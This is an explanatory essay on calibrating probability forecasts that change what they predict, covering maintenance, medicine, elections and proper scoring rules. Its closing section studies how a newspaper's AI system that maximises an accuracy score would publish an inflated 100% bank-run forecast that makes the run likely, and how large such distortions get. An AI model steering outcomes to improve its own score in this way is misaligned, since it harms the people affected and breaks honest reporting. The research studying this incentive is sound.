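# Calibration when an AI system's own actions change what it is predicting

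## What calibration means when a forecast changes the outcome

A probability forecast gives the chance that an event will happen, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow or a 5% chance that a borrower will stop repaying a loan. Forecasts are calibrated when their probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, it should rain on about 70 of every 100 days with a 70% forecast. Weather services, hospitals, banks and developers of machine-learning models all check forecasts this way.

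Checking the calibration of a rain forecast is simple because the forecast has no effect on the weather. But a bank that expects a loan applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) used this example to bring the problem into machine learning in *Performative Prediction*, a paper that first appeared in 2020. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts, either directly or through the decisions people base on it. The sociologist Robert K. Merton had already described the self-fulfilling prophecy in a 1948 essay, using the example of a sound bank that fails because its depositors believe a rumour that it is failing. Economists and social scientists went on studying such effects, while machine learning, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) observe in *Performative Prediction*, developed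 on the assumption that data come from a process no model can disturb.

### Three ways to score a forecast

Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, gives calibration a very plain definition. Take a set of forecasts p₁, …, p_d and record each outcome y as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The forecasts are calibrated on that set if the sum of the p's equals the sum of the y's, which means that they give the right number of events without saying which ones. The usual requirement is stricter and asks for agreement separately among the cases with the same stated probability. A reliability table lays this out. Here is one for an invented forecaster over 200 days:

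| Forecast chance of rain | Days | Days with rain | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 11 | 11% |
| 40% | 60 | 23 | 38% |
| 80% | 40 | 33 | 83% |

Every observed share is within three percentage points of the forecast, which is good calibration for so few days. Good calibration is useful for making decisions. In Höltgen's example, carrying an umbrella on a dry day causes 1 unit of annoyance and getting wet without one causes 3, so carrying the umbrella is the better choice whenever the chance of rain exceeds 25%. Someone who followed that rule with the forecasts in the table would expect 74 units of annoyance over the 200 days and would actually experience 77.

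A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without being useful. It rained on 67 of the 200 days, so a forecaster who announced 33.5% every morning would have been perfectly calibrated but wouldn't have helped anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. That forecaster lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to cases where the event happens than to cases where it does not. The common measure of discrimination is the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that a randomly chosen case with the outcome received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen case without it, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 means no discrimination, and 1 means a perfect ranking. The forecaster in the table scores 0.81, and the constant forecaster scores 0.5.

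The AUC depends only on the ranking, so it does not measure calibration. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. Among 894 women, the model had an AUC of 0.91, but there were 23% more malignant tumours than its probabilities implied. Dividing every probability by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, but no woman would then qualify for advanced surgery.

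The Brier score combines the two qualities. It is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome,

BS = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²,

so lower is better and 0 is perfect. The forecaster in the table scores 0.149 and the constant one 0.223. The score splits into a part for miscalibration and a part for how informative the forecasts are. In the table the first part is tiny, below 0.001, and nearly all of the remaining error reflects how hard it is to tell wet days from dry ones.

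All of these measures assume that the outcome would have been the same if the forecast had been different. This is true of rain, which doesn't depend on whether people carry umbrellas. Writers sometimes state this assumption but more often leave it out. In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) trace it to a 1956 paper by McCarthy on how to pay forecasters, which lists among its assumptions that neither the forecaster nor the client can influence the event. In *Performative Risk Control*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out that the large literature on calibrating models with statistical guarantees assumes a fixed data source.

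A good calibration record on a large sample is strong evidence about calibration in the rest of the population. Höltgen shows that if a method's forecasts are off by 20 points on average over a whole population, fewer than four in a thousand samples of 500 cases would show an error smaller than 5 points. This evidence applies to future cases only if they belong to the same population as the past ones, and acting on a forecast can mean that they don't.

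### One machine and several probabilities

Suppose a machine has a 40% chance of failing within the month if the maintenance crew leaves it alone and a 10% chance if the crew services it. The crew services it whenever the forecast chance of failure exceeds 30%. What should the forecast be?

Write R(p) for the actual chance of failure after a forecast of p. Then

R(p) = 10% if p > 30%, and R(p) = 40% if p ≤ 30%.

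The crew goes in if the forecast chance of failure is above 30%, which lowers the actual chance to 10%. Otherwise the crew stays away and the chance is 40%. No forecast p therefore equals the resulting failure rate, R(p). More data or a better model would not help, because the problem is asking for a single number.

Boeken and colleagues find the same problem in an epidemic where officials impose social distancing if and only if the forecast probability of many infections exceeds one half. They solve it with a conditional forecast, which gives one probability for each action that people could take in response. For the machine, the conditional forecast is 40% if it is left alone and 10% if it is serviced, and this is correct whatever the crew does in response.

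The pair stays correct only if servicing is the only way the forecast affects the machine. If operators who hear "40%" also run the machine more gently, the failure rate without service is no longer 40%, and the forecast would have to account for the gentler running. The pair is also hard to check, because each machine is either serviced or left alone and so tests only one of the two forecasts. If the crew services every machine, the 40% could be badly wrong and the failure records would not show it.

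The example also shows that ordinary scores can favor a forecast that leads to more breakdowns. With 1,000 such machines and a forecast of 40% for each, the crew services all of them and 100 fail. The observed rate is 10%, so the reliability table shows an error of 30 points. If the forecast is 25%, the crew services none and 400 fail, which reduces the error to 15 points but adds 300 breakdowns.

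The AUC can mislead too. Suppose there are equal numbers of worn machines, with the probabilities above, and newer machines that fail 20% of the time if left alone, and the forecasts are 40% for the worn ones and 20% for the newer ones. If nobody acts, the AUC is 0.62. If the crew services the worn machines, the AUC falls to 0.40, worse than random guessing, because the machines with the higher forecasts are now the safer ones. Yet the overall failure rate has halved, from 30% to 15%. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) proves a related result about medical models. If a model is well calibrated both on the historical records and after doctors start to act on it, it has left the outcomes of the patients it describes unchanged, because the same forecasts can fit both times only if the outcome frequencies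 are the same.

### Four things a stated probability can mean

"This machine has a 40% chance of failing" sounds like one claim. It could be any of several, and they call for different tests.

The speaker may mean the baseline probability, the chance of the outcome if nobody acts on the forecast. For the machine this is 40%. The crew presumably had this probability in mind when it chose a cutoff of 30%, since the cutoff is meant to find machines that need attention. In practice, "nobody acts" needs a careful definition, because a patient may already be on medication when the doctor calculates a risk. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) therefore defines a "factual risk" as the risk if the patient's current lifestyle and medication stay as they are.

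A conditional forecast gives both the baseline probability of failure and the probability of failure after service. The baseline alone does not show whether acting is worthwhile. Zezulka and Genin's *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes* discusses caseworkers at an employment office who read that a jobseeker is at high risk of long-term unemployment. One caseworker may take this to mean "unless you intervene" and offer a training place, while another may take it to mean "no matter what you do" and give the place to someone else. Similarly, if the machine's baseline probability of failure is 40%, there is reason to send the crew if service would lower it to 10%, but not if it would stay at 40%.

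Alternatively, the number may be a self-consistent forecast, one that equals the probability of the outcome once the forecast has been made and acted on. With the sharp cutoff at 30%, the machine has no such forecast. Economists proved in the 1950s that one always exists when the outcome varies continuously with the forecast. For example, if the crew services a share of the machines equal to the forecast, then R(p) = 40% − 0.3p, and p = R(p) at p ≈ 30.8%. Of 1,000 machines, the crew services about 308, and about 308 fail. The forecast matches the failure rate, but about three times as many machines fail as would if the crew serviced every machine.

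Zezulka and Genin consider this a serious objection to making self-consistency the goal, and the arithmetic supports them. Their example is pneumonia patients with asthma, who had low death rates in past records because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A model trained on those records rates them as low-risk, and doctors who relied on it would send them home, where they would do worse. A forecaster who wanted only to be right could assign these patients a moderate risk, which would lead to a moderate level of care and moderate results. The forecast would then match the outcomes, so a reliability table would not show the harm.

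Finally, the number may be an average over past deployments under an old policy (the rule an institution uses to choose actions based on what it observes). Suppose the factory serviced a random half of its machines before any forecasts existed, but has since dropped that routine. The failure rate in its records is 25%, so a model fitted to them will output 25%. That accurately summarizes the past, but it is below the cutoff, so the crew now services nothing and 40% of the machines fail.

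Many real models produce this fourth kind of number while their users read it as the first. *Prediction meets causal inference* (van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of QRISK3, a British calculator of the ten-year risk of heart attack or stroke. The data used to develop it included people who began taking statins, which lower that risk, during follow-up. According to *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions*, British guidelines recommend that doctors consider statins when a patient's QRISK score is above 10%. A doctor making that decision needs the patient's risk without statins, but the calculator gives a lower number. The difference depends on how many people in the data took statins and how well the drugs worked.

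Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that introducing a predictive model into an institution is itself a change of policy. If so, an average measured under the old policy starts to go out of date when people begin to use it, unless they keep acting as they did before.

### How a forecast reaches the data

In the machine example, the forecast changes the outcome because the crew reads it and acts. The same happens when lenders set interest rates based on risk, and when hospital programmes send extra help to patients with a high forecast risk of readmission. The institution usually wants this effect. Hospitals predict readmissions in order to prevent some of them, so a forecast that turns out wrong for that reason has served its purpose.

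Other forecasts change outcomes without any institution making a decision, because people react to what they read. If a navigation service predicts that a road will be clear, drivers switch to it and traffic builds up. The same forecast reaches many people at once, and its effect depends on how many of them respond.

A system's choices can also determine which outcomes are observed. A bank, for example, learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) counts this among the feedback loops of machine learning, although it changes which outcomes are recorded and need not change anyone's behaviour. If the bank refuses every applicant with a forecast default risk above 15%, its reliability table has no rows above 15%. Applicants whom the model wrongly places at 30% could all have been excellent borrowers, and the bank would never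 find out. Outcomes that are visible only when the system takes a certain action are called selective outcomes.

People can also change their features, the facts about themselves that a model takes as input, to get a better score. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes a family that learns that a model of student success counts the books in a household, and buys books. The score rises but the student's prospects don't change, so a smaller share of students with any given score now succeeds. A borrower who pays off debts to improve a credit score is a less clear case, since having fewer debts may lower the risk of default.

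These routes often operate together, and a fix for one may not fix another. Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest that a bank could deal with the effect of interest rates by forecasting default separately for each rate. That would not address applicants who rearrange their finances to suit the model.

### The distribution map

Perdomo and colleagues introduced a function that can describe all of this, the distribution map D. Let θ stand for a model's parameters, the numbers that determine what it predicts for every input. D(θ) is the probability distribution over pairs (x, y) of features and outcomes that would be seen if the model with parameters θ were deployed. For the machine, θ is the stated probability p, and D(θ) has a 10% failure rate when p is above 30% and a 40% failure rate otherwise. Standard machine learning is the special case in which D(θ) is the same for every θ.

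The expected loss of a deployed model is then

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ),

where ℓ is a measure of error such as the squared gap in the Brier score. The model appears twice, once as the thing under test and once as a cause of the test data. (Performative stability and performative optimality, two standards that matter for lenders who keep retraining their models, differ in how they treat this double role.) The map is also largely unknown in practice. A bank that has only ever deployed one model has seen D at one point, and whatever it believes about the rest is a causal claim about what would happen under other models.

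Statisticians call changes in data over time drift, and performative effects are easy to mistake for ordinary drift. Fybish and Susnjak distinguish changes caused by deploying the model from changes with outside causes, such as an ageing population. In the basic framework, the data distribution D depends only on the deployed model, so deploying the same model twice produces the same distribution both times. This is a simplification, because people remember earlier models and circumstances change for other reasons, but it isolates the effect of deployment.

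Whether the forecasts themselves changed the failure rate matters most when someone tries to correct the model. If wear and tear raises the failure rate of unserviced machines from 40% to 50% over a year, whatever the model forecasts, a model refitted to recent records will catch up. If instead the rate falls from 40% to 10% because forecasts of 40% keep prompting a crew to service the machines, a refitted model will forecast 10%, the crew will stop coming, and the rate will return to 40%. Both changes look alike in the factory's records at first, because a forecast that used to match the failure rate no longer does. To tell them apart, the factory could leave a few randomly chosen machines unserviced whatever their forecast, though some of them will have breakdowns that servicing would have prevented. If the failure rate of these machines holds at 40% while the rate among the others falls,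 the servicing explains the change.

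## Election, economic and epidemic forecasts

Any single number a forecaster gives for the machine with the 30% cutoff turns out wrong. The economist Oskar Morgenstern thought economic forecasters were generally in this position. According to Perdomo's (2025) summary in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, he argued in a 1928 thesis that publishing a forecast can make it false. If a ministry forecasts a high price for wheat, for example, farmers may plant more, which lowers the price. The ministry could allow for this by announcing a lower price, but farmers would react to that number too, and it isn't obvious that any number would still be right after they reacted to it.

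Two 1954 papers proved that, under fairly mild conditions, there is a public forecast that stays correct after people react to it. Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, studied the market for a commodity whose suppliers base their price expectations on a public forecast. Herbert Simon studied elections in which voters react to published polls. Some voters may move to the candidate who is ahead (the bandwagon effect) and others to the one who is behind (the underdog effect).

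### Why a correct forecast usually exists

Suppose a candidate would get 55% of the vote if nobody published a forecast. Voters lean towards the underdog, so each percentage point by which a published forecast exceeds 50% lowers the candidate's share by 0.2 percentage points. If a pollster publishes 55%, the result is 54%. If the pollster publishes 54% instead, the result is 54.2%. The forecast that comes true is about 54.17%. With a bandwagon effect of the same size, publishing 55% leads to a result of 56%, and the forecast that comes true is 56.25%.

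The general argument can be drawn in a square, with the forecast along the bottom and the resulting outcome up the side, both running from 0 to 100%. On the diagonal from bottom left to top right, the outcome equals the forecast. A curve across the square shows the outcome that each forecast would produce. Because no outcome can be below 0 or above 100%, the curve starts on or above the diagonal at the left edge and ends on or below it at the right edge. If the curve has no breaks, it must touch or cross the diagonal somewhere, and any forecast at which it does is self-consistent. Simon used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, as did Grunberg and Modigliani. The theorem extends this argument to forecasts of several quantities at once.

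The curve has to be continuous because a curve with a jump can skip over the diagonal. The machine's curve does this at the 30% cutoff, where it drops from above the diagonal to below it.

The theorem guarantees at least one correct forecast, but there may be several. Suppose a bank's depositors watch one another, and publishing a probability p of failure makes the actual probability 3p² − 2p³. The published and actual probabilities are then equal at 0, 50% and 100%, so a forecaster will be right whether they announce that the bank is safe or that it is certain to fail. Depositors would prefer the first announcement, but accuracy gives the forecaster no reason to choose it over the second.

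Finding a correct forecast is harder than proving that one exists. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, objects that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know the whole curve, including how far suppliers believe public forecasts. If suppliers believe only half of what they hear, both the curve and the correct forecast are different. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, weakened the existence result. In Jordan's model of an economy of traders facing uncertainty, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist, even if the economy is otherwise well-behaved, unless the forecast relies on a very narrow class of data.

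Palacio-Vera's own model lets people learn from their forecasting errors, and the result depends on how they respond to one another. In a traffic jam, drivers want to do the opposite of what they expect most others to do. A correct public forecast is then possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how many people believe it. In a bank run, people want to do what the others do. A forecast that everyone believes comes true because they believe it, so the forecaster's main difficulty is being believed.

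### Forecasts that switch between two numbers

Perdomo, one of the researchers who introduced performative prediction, returned to the question in 2025, seeking a practical procedure for finding correct forecasts without assuming a continuous curve. In this setting, a forecast can change a person's outcome y but not the features x it is based on. For instance, a predicted risk of heart disease may change a patient's treatment but can't change their past smoking.

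Perdomo also asks for more than a correct average. A forecaster is performatively multicalibrated, to within a tolerance ε, if

|E[c(x, p)(y − p)]| ≤ ε for every test c in a chosen collection C,

where p is the forecast and y is the outcome that follows once p is public. Each test gives weights to cases according to their features and forecasts. A test that gives every case a weight of 1 checks only that the average forecast equals the average outcome, which is the standard that Simon and Grunberg and Modigliani used. A test that gives weight 1 to smokers with forecasts near 20%, and 0 to everyone else, checks calibration in that group. For yes-or-no outcomes, passing every such test means that the real outcomes look, to a matching set of tests, just like outcomes drawn at random with the forecast probabilities. Someone who saw only these data could easily conclude that the forecasts had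 no influence on events.

The procedure comes from online calibration, a problem that looks harder. In each round, a forecaster makes a forecast, and an opponent who has seen it can choose whichever outcome most damages the forecaster's calibration. Researchers already had algorithms that stay calibrated over many rounds against any opponent. A public that reacts to forecasts is one possible opponent, and usually a less hostile one, so the same algorithms work against it.

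Perdomo's method runs such an algorithm for n rounds on real cases and keeps the forecasting rule it used in each round. For every later case, it picks one of the n rules at random and issues that rule's forecast. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error on every test is at most

Regret(n)/n + 4√((log|C| + log(1/δ))/n),

where Regret(n) is the algorithm's guaranteed limit on its total error over the n rounds, and |C| is the number of tests.

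One suitable algorithm is K29, which Vovk and colleagues published in 2005. It uses a kernel k, a function that measures how similar two cases and their forecasts are. Before making forecast number t, it computes for each candidate forecast p

S(p) = Σ k((xₜ, p), (xᵢ, pᵢ))(yᵢ − pᵢ),

summing over all earlier rounds i. This is the total of past errors, with more weight on errors made in similar cases with forecasts similar to p. A positive S(p) means that forecasts like p have been too low. If S(1) is zero or positive, the algorithm forecasts 1, and if S(0) is zero or negative, it forecasts 0. Otherwise it searches for a p between the two at which S(p) = 0, so that past errors in both directions cancel out.

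This works because the next error can't increase the accumulated error, whatever the outcome. If S(p) is zero, there is no accumulated error near p to increase. If past forecasts were too low even near 1 and the algorithm forecasts 1, the new error can only be zero or in the opposite direction. The total error after T rounds therefore grows no faster than the square root of T, and the average error shrinks towards zero.

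The search for S(p) = 0 requires S to be continuous, which the forecaster can ensure by choosing a continuous kernel. The curve relating outcomes to forecasts can have any number of jumps. Perdomo's approach therefore requires continuity in the tests rather than in people's behaviour.

In the machine example, the crew stays away when the forecast is 30%, and 40% of machines fail, so the forecast is 10 points too low. When the forecast is just above 30%, the crew comes and 10% fail, so the forecast is about 20 points too high. The errors cancel if the forecaster gives the lower forecast two thirds of the time and the higher forecast one third of the time. The overall failure rate is then ⅔ × 40% + ⅓ × 10% = 30%, which matches the average forecast.

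Whether this counts as calibration depends on how finely the forecasts are grouped. A reliability table that puts both forecasts under "30%" shows a perfect match, while one with separate rows for 30% and 30.1% shows errors of 10 and 20 points. The introduction to Perdomo's paper describes forecasts that pass all bounded tests, but the formal theorem covers only tests that vary continuously with the forecast, and these can't distinguish two forecasts that are almost equal. *From Fairness to Infinity* (Dwork, Hays and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to discontinuous tests by randomising between two nearly identical forecasts in each round. Its guarantee allows outcomes to depend on the odds with which the algorithm chooses between the two forecasts, but not on which one it draws. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the maintenance crew, which acts on the number it hears.

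The method also needs a lot of data. With K29, ten tests and 95% confidence, Perdomo's formula limits the error to about 1.2 percentage points after a million rounds. After 100 rounds the limit is above 100 points, so it guarantees nothing. A hospital or school system might collect enough cases, but a forecaster of national elections will not.

### Calibrated forecasts with the largest possible error

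Perdomo warns that forecasts can meet this standard and still be as inaccurate as possible. In the example, an event has probability p + 0.01 after any forecast p up to 0.5, and p − 0.01 after any higher forecast. Again no single forecast is exactly right, but each is off by only one percentage point. A forecaster who alternates at random between 0.5 and a number slightly above it passes every continuous test to any desired precision, because the errors of +0.01 and −0.01 cancel.

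The average squared error of these forecasts is about 0.25, the same as for a 50% forecast on a fair coin toss, and no other forecast in this example has a larger error. If the forecast is 0 instead, the event happens 1% of the time and the average squared error is 0.01. A forecast of 1 also gives 0.01, because the event then happens 99% of the time. Forecasts of 0 and 1 are therefore far more accurate, although both are slightly miscalibrated.

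A similar conflict arises in the machine example. A forecaster who alternates between just below and just above 30% has a squared error of about 0.21, and 30% of the machines fail. If the forecaster always says 31%, the crew services every machine and only 10% fail. That forecast is 21 percentage points too high, but its squared error is about 0.13.

Perdomo concludes that a good forecaster in such settings has to steer events as well as match them. But squared error gives poor directions for steering. In the example of the self-fulfilling event, it rates forecasts of 0 and 1 as equally good, even if the event is a pupil leaving school. Someone has to decide which outcome is better, and Perdomo notes that the measure of loss can include that judgement. (How to reward forecasters who can influence the result is a problem of its own.)

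### A separate forecast for each response

Conditional forecasts remove the need to find a self-consistent number. For example, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change forecasts global temperatures under several air pollution scenarios.

In the Covid-19 example of Boeken and colleagues, a large outbreak always occurs without social distancing and never occurs with it. The correct conditional forecast is therefore a 100% chance of a large outbreak without distancing and a 0% chance with it. If officials choose the option with the lower forecast chance, they impose distancing, few people fall ill, and the forecast for that option is right.

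Boeken and colleagues also proved exactly when a causal diagram guarantees that this will work. A causal diagram has an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. They showed in Theorem 1 that a correct conditional forecast exists for every way the world could behave consistent with a given diagram if and only if the variable in the condition, such as the officials' decision, separates the forecast from the outcome. This means that once the decision is known, the forecast must carry no further information about the outcome.

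Separation can fail in two ways. First, the forecast may affect the outcome by a second route, as with the operators who run their machines more gently. Families might read the forecast and stay at home of their own accord, for example. Second, officials may impose distancing if either the forecast or their private reports from hospitals are alarming. If they acted despite a mild forecast, the hospital reports must have been bad, so the epidemic in that region is probably worse than in other regions that imposed distancing. The infection rate under distancing then differs according to the forecast, even though the forecast affects infections only through the officials' decision. Conditioning on the hospital reports as well would restore the separation.

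The theorem is only about what the diagram alone can guarantee, so a particular case can still have a correct forecast without separation, just as a smooth curve has a self-consistent forecast. The Covid-19 example is deliberately simple and gives no evidence of how strongly real officials or families respond to forecasts. Boeken and colleagues also mention forecasting only a short time ahead, before any new public health measures are likely to have much effect, as Bracher and colleagues did for Covid-19 in 2021. Such forecasts are easier to check but less useful to officials deciding whether to introduce the measures.

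Conditional forecasts work well when a few identifiable people choose between a few options. An election forecast reaches millions of people who each decide privately whether to vote, so the forecaster cannot practically publish a probability for every combination of their decisions. This problem is greater the more strongly voters react to the forecast.

### How election forecasts affect voters

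Political scientists often describe the decision to vote with the inequality P × B + D > C. P is the voter's perceived chance of casting the deciding vote, B is the benefit if the preferred candidate wins, D is the sense of civic duty, and C is the cost of voting. A forecast that makes the result look settled lowers P, so some people may decide not to vote.

In the first of two experiments in *Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020), 4,151 Americans read about an invented Senate race. Some saw the favoured candidate's expected share of the vote, some saw the chance of winning, and some saw both. People who saw a 55% share expected the candidate to get 56.5% of the vote on average, while those who saw the equivalent 87% chance of winning expected 64.6%, a landslide. Nearly one in ten of those who saw only a probability appear to have mistaken it for a vote share.

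In the second experiment, 1,171 participants each started with $15 and played five rounds of a game on randomly assigned teams. Voting cost $1 and raised the team's chance of winning. Each player gained $2 if the team won and lost $2 if it didn't. Before deciding whether to vote, players saw an expected vote share and a probability of winning, both set at random. A probability 20 points away from even odds reduced voting by 3.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 5.1), and one 40 points away reduced it by 6.9 (3.6 to 10.2). The researchers detected no effect of the vote share, but the shares ranged only from 40% to 60%, which made an effect harder to detect.

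Critics responded quickly, and Gelman (2020), a statistician, collected their arguments in *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout*. Nate Silver, the founder of the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, said the first experiment showed that people were underconfident, which contradicted the paper's main claim. Participants who read "87%" put the chance of winning at about 70% on average, which partly supports Silver, but they also expected a landslide. Matt Grossman suggested that voters may discount the probability and still think the race isn't close.

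Oleg Urminsky, who had run similar experiments with Lucy Shen, agreed that probabilities make a lead look larger but doubted that they affect turnout. Across four of their studies, with 854 people, the forecast's format did not significantly affect whether people said they would vote. Urminsky also pointed out that the misperception is smallest in close races, where a few abstentions could matter, and largest in races where only a great many could change the result. One of Westwood's team replied that people give up nothing by saying they will vote. In the team's own first experiment, about 93% said they would vote regardless of what they had read, and differences appeared only when voting cost money. Gelman found the null result too noisy to settle anything. He was generally sceptical that small interventions have large effects, and concluded that he didn't know whether forecasts could swing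 an election.

A later study suggests a small effect in the opposite direction. During the 2022 US midterms, Yang, Cai and colleagues, in *Swaying the Public?*, showed 1,327 people in 15 states regularly updated forecasts of elections for governor. The forecasts provoked emotional responses and slightly increased people's intention to take part. The setting was more realistic than a game played for a few dollars, but the study measured intentions, not votes.

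The evidence from actual ballots concerns exit polls, which give voters stronger information than forecasts do. *Exit polls, turnout, and bandwagon voting* (Morton, Muller and colleagues, 2015) uses a reform of French voting times. Before the reform, people in some overseas territories voted after exit polls had revealed the national result, and according to Westwood and colleagues, this lowered turnout there by 12 percentage points. Because an exit poll leaves almost no doubt about the winner, this figure is better read as an upper limit on what a forecast of 80% or 90% might do.

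Lower turnout doesn't by itself make a forecast wrong. Suppose the polls put a candidate at 52% of the vote with a standard error of 2 points, which Gelman notes is an 84% chance of winning. If publishing "84%" keeps 5% of each candidate's supporters at home, the expected share is still 52% and the forecast is still right. If it keeps 5% of the favourite's supporters at home and none of the opponent's, the expected share drops to 50.7% and the chance of winning to about 64%. If the number of the favourite's supporters who stay at home is proportional to how far the forecast exceeds 50%, the self-consistent forecast is about 72%.

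In Westwood and colleagues' game, players on the leading side reacted no differently from players on the trailing side. The researchers' argument that forecasts may have hurt Hillary Clinton in 2016 therefore depends heavily on who sees the forecasts, and they found that the audiences of forecasting websites leaned left. In their *Response to FiveThirtyEight's Podcast about our paper, "Projecting confidence"*, they accepted that their work could not show whether forecasts had been decisive. Voters may also switch sides instead of staying at home. In *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues attribute bandwagon voting to mental shortcuts and underdog voting to a concern for fairness, and both motives could well be at work in the same electorate. A reader of Gelman's post proposed that forecasters should allow for the effect of their own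 publication, but they would need to know the size and even the direction of these reactions, which no study has measured well enough.

A forecast can also change other forecasts. On election night in 2018, an error in how FiveThirtyEight's live model handled partial counts led it to briefly give the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the House of Representatives. Westwood and colleagues report that the odds of a Republican win on the betting site PredictIt then rose above 50%, and that US government bond yields briefly rose by 0.02 to 0.04 percentage points. Anyone who treated the betting odds as independent confirmation of the model would have counted the same error twice.

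Betting odds have since become much more prominent. Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* (2025) describes how the prediction market company Kalshi agreed in late 2025 to supply live odds to CNN and CNBC. Before the November 2026 midterms, Fortune (2026) reported that traders could stake billions of dollars on the results, and that local election offices were discussing how to explain to the public that odds are neither polls nor vote counts. Democracy Docket's *Election officials warn of the casino-ification of voting* raised the concern that long odds could discourage a candidate's supporters from voting. Westwood and colleagues found this effect in their game, but these reports do not measure it among real voters.

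## Forecasters rewarded for accuracy

A proper scoring rule is a reward under which forecasters earn the most, on average, by reporting what they really believe. The Brier score works this way if lower scores earn more. So does the logarithmic score, which is based on the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Developers use the logarithmic score to train large language models. These rules encourage honesty only if the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. A forecaster who can affect the outcome may also earn more by making it easier to predict.

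### A forecast that causes a bank run

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) give an example in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. A newspaper's AI system predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the newspaper publishes a probability p, the chance of a run becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

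The product is zero when p is 10%, 60% or 90%, so these three forecasts are self-consistent. The quadratic score, a rescaled Brier score, is 1 − 2(p − y)², where y is 1 if there is a run and 0 if there isn't. On average, the forecasts score as follows:

| Published forecast | Resulting chance of a run | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.838 |
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.844 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.820 |
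| 60% | 60% | 0.520 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.820 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.892 |

The best honest forecasts, 10% and 90%, score 0.82. A forecast of 100% causes a run 94.6% of the time and scores 2 × 0.946 − 1 = 0.892, more than any other forecast. An AI system that maximised this score would therefore forecast 100% and probably cause a run, even though a forecast of 10% would have left the bank with a 90% chance of avoiding one. Its forecast would also be about five percentage points too high.

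If q is the chance of a run after the forecast, the average score is

1 − 2(p − q)² − 2q(1 − q).

The term 2(p − q)² is a penalty for error, and 2q(1 − q) is a penalty for how unpredictable the event is. A weather forecaster can reduce only the first, by being honest, while the newspaper's AI can reduce both. An honest forecast of 90% incurs no penalty for error and 0.18 for unpredictability, while a forecast of 100% incurs about 0.006 for error and 0.102 for unpredictability.

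The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty for calling an event certain when it doesn't happen, so it rules out a forecast of 100%. But it does not prevent the run, because the forecast with the highest average score is about 97%, which leads to a run 94% of the time.

### How large the errors get

Let G(p) be the average score for an honest forecast of p when the forecast has no influence. For any smooth proper scoring rule, the forecast with the highest score, if it lies strictly between 0 and 100%, satisfies

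p − f(p) = f′(p) × G′(p)/G″(p).

The left side is the error in the forecast. On the right, f′(p) is the sensitivity, or how many points the outcome's probability moves for each point of change in the forecast. G′ measures what the forecaster gains by shifting that probability, and G″ measures the penalty for misreporting it. A self-consistent forecast has no error, so it satisfies the equation only if the right side is also zero. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that if f is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, this almost never happens.

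For the quadratic score, G′(p)/G″(p) is p − ½, so the error is at most half the sensitivity. For the logarithmic score, the limit is about 22% of the sensitivity. Even modest influence can produce a noticeable error. Suppose an event has a 70% chance after a forecast of 70%, and each extra point of forecast raises the chance by 0.2 points. A forecast of 76.7% then earns the highest expected quadratic score, but the event happens only 71.3% of the time after that forecast.

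In simulations with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues found that the limit for the quadratic score is exact for sensitivities up to 0.5. They also generated 1,000 random linear relationships between forecasts and probabilities for events with five outcomes. Among the 948 whose calculations finished in the time allowed, the average distance between the highest-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities was 0.10, about the same as putting one outcome 7 percentage points too high and another 7 too low. Errors tended to be larger when the self-consistent forecast was far from giving all five outcomes equal chances, and this mattered somewhat more than the amount of influence the forecast had. These random relationships give the forecaster a lot of influence, so the average isn't an estimate of errors in real markets or elections.

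### Can a better scoring rule fix this?

With two outcomes, the designer can ensure that the forecaster always does best with a nearly self-consistent forecast by choosing a G that grows exponentially, provided the designer knows an upper limit on the sensitivity. G′/G″ is then the same at every probability, and the designer can make it as small as they like.

Oesterheld and colleagues proved that any scoring rule that guarantees small errors must reward accuracy very unevenly, and that the imbalance grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. If the sensitivity is at most 0.5 and the designer wants errors below one percentage point, accuracy on predictions near 67% has to count about 4,000 times as much as accuracy on predictions near 50%. A model trained this way might learn very little about events with roughly even odds.

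The exponential rule also scores some self-consistent forecasts higher than others. In the bank example, a rule that rises with the probability of a run gives its highest score to a forecast near 90%, and one that falls with that probability gives its highest score to a forecast near 10%. The designer therefore has to decide which outcome is better, as Perdomo concluded about steering by squared error.

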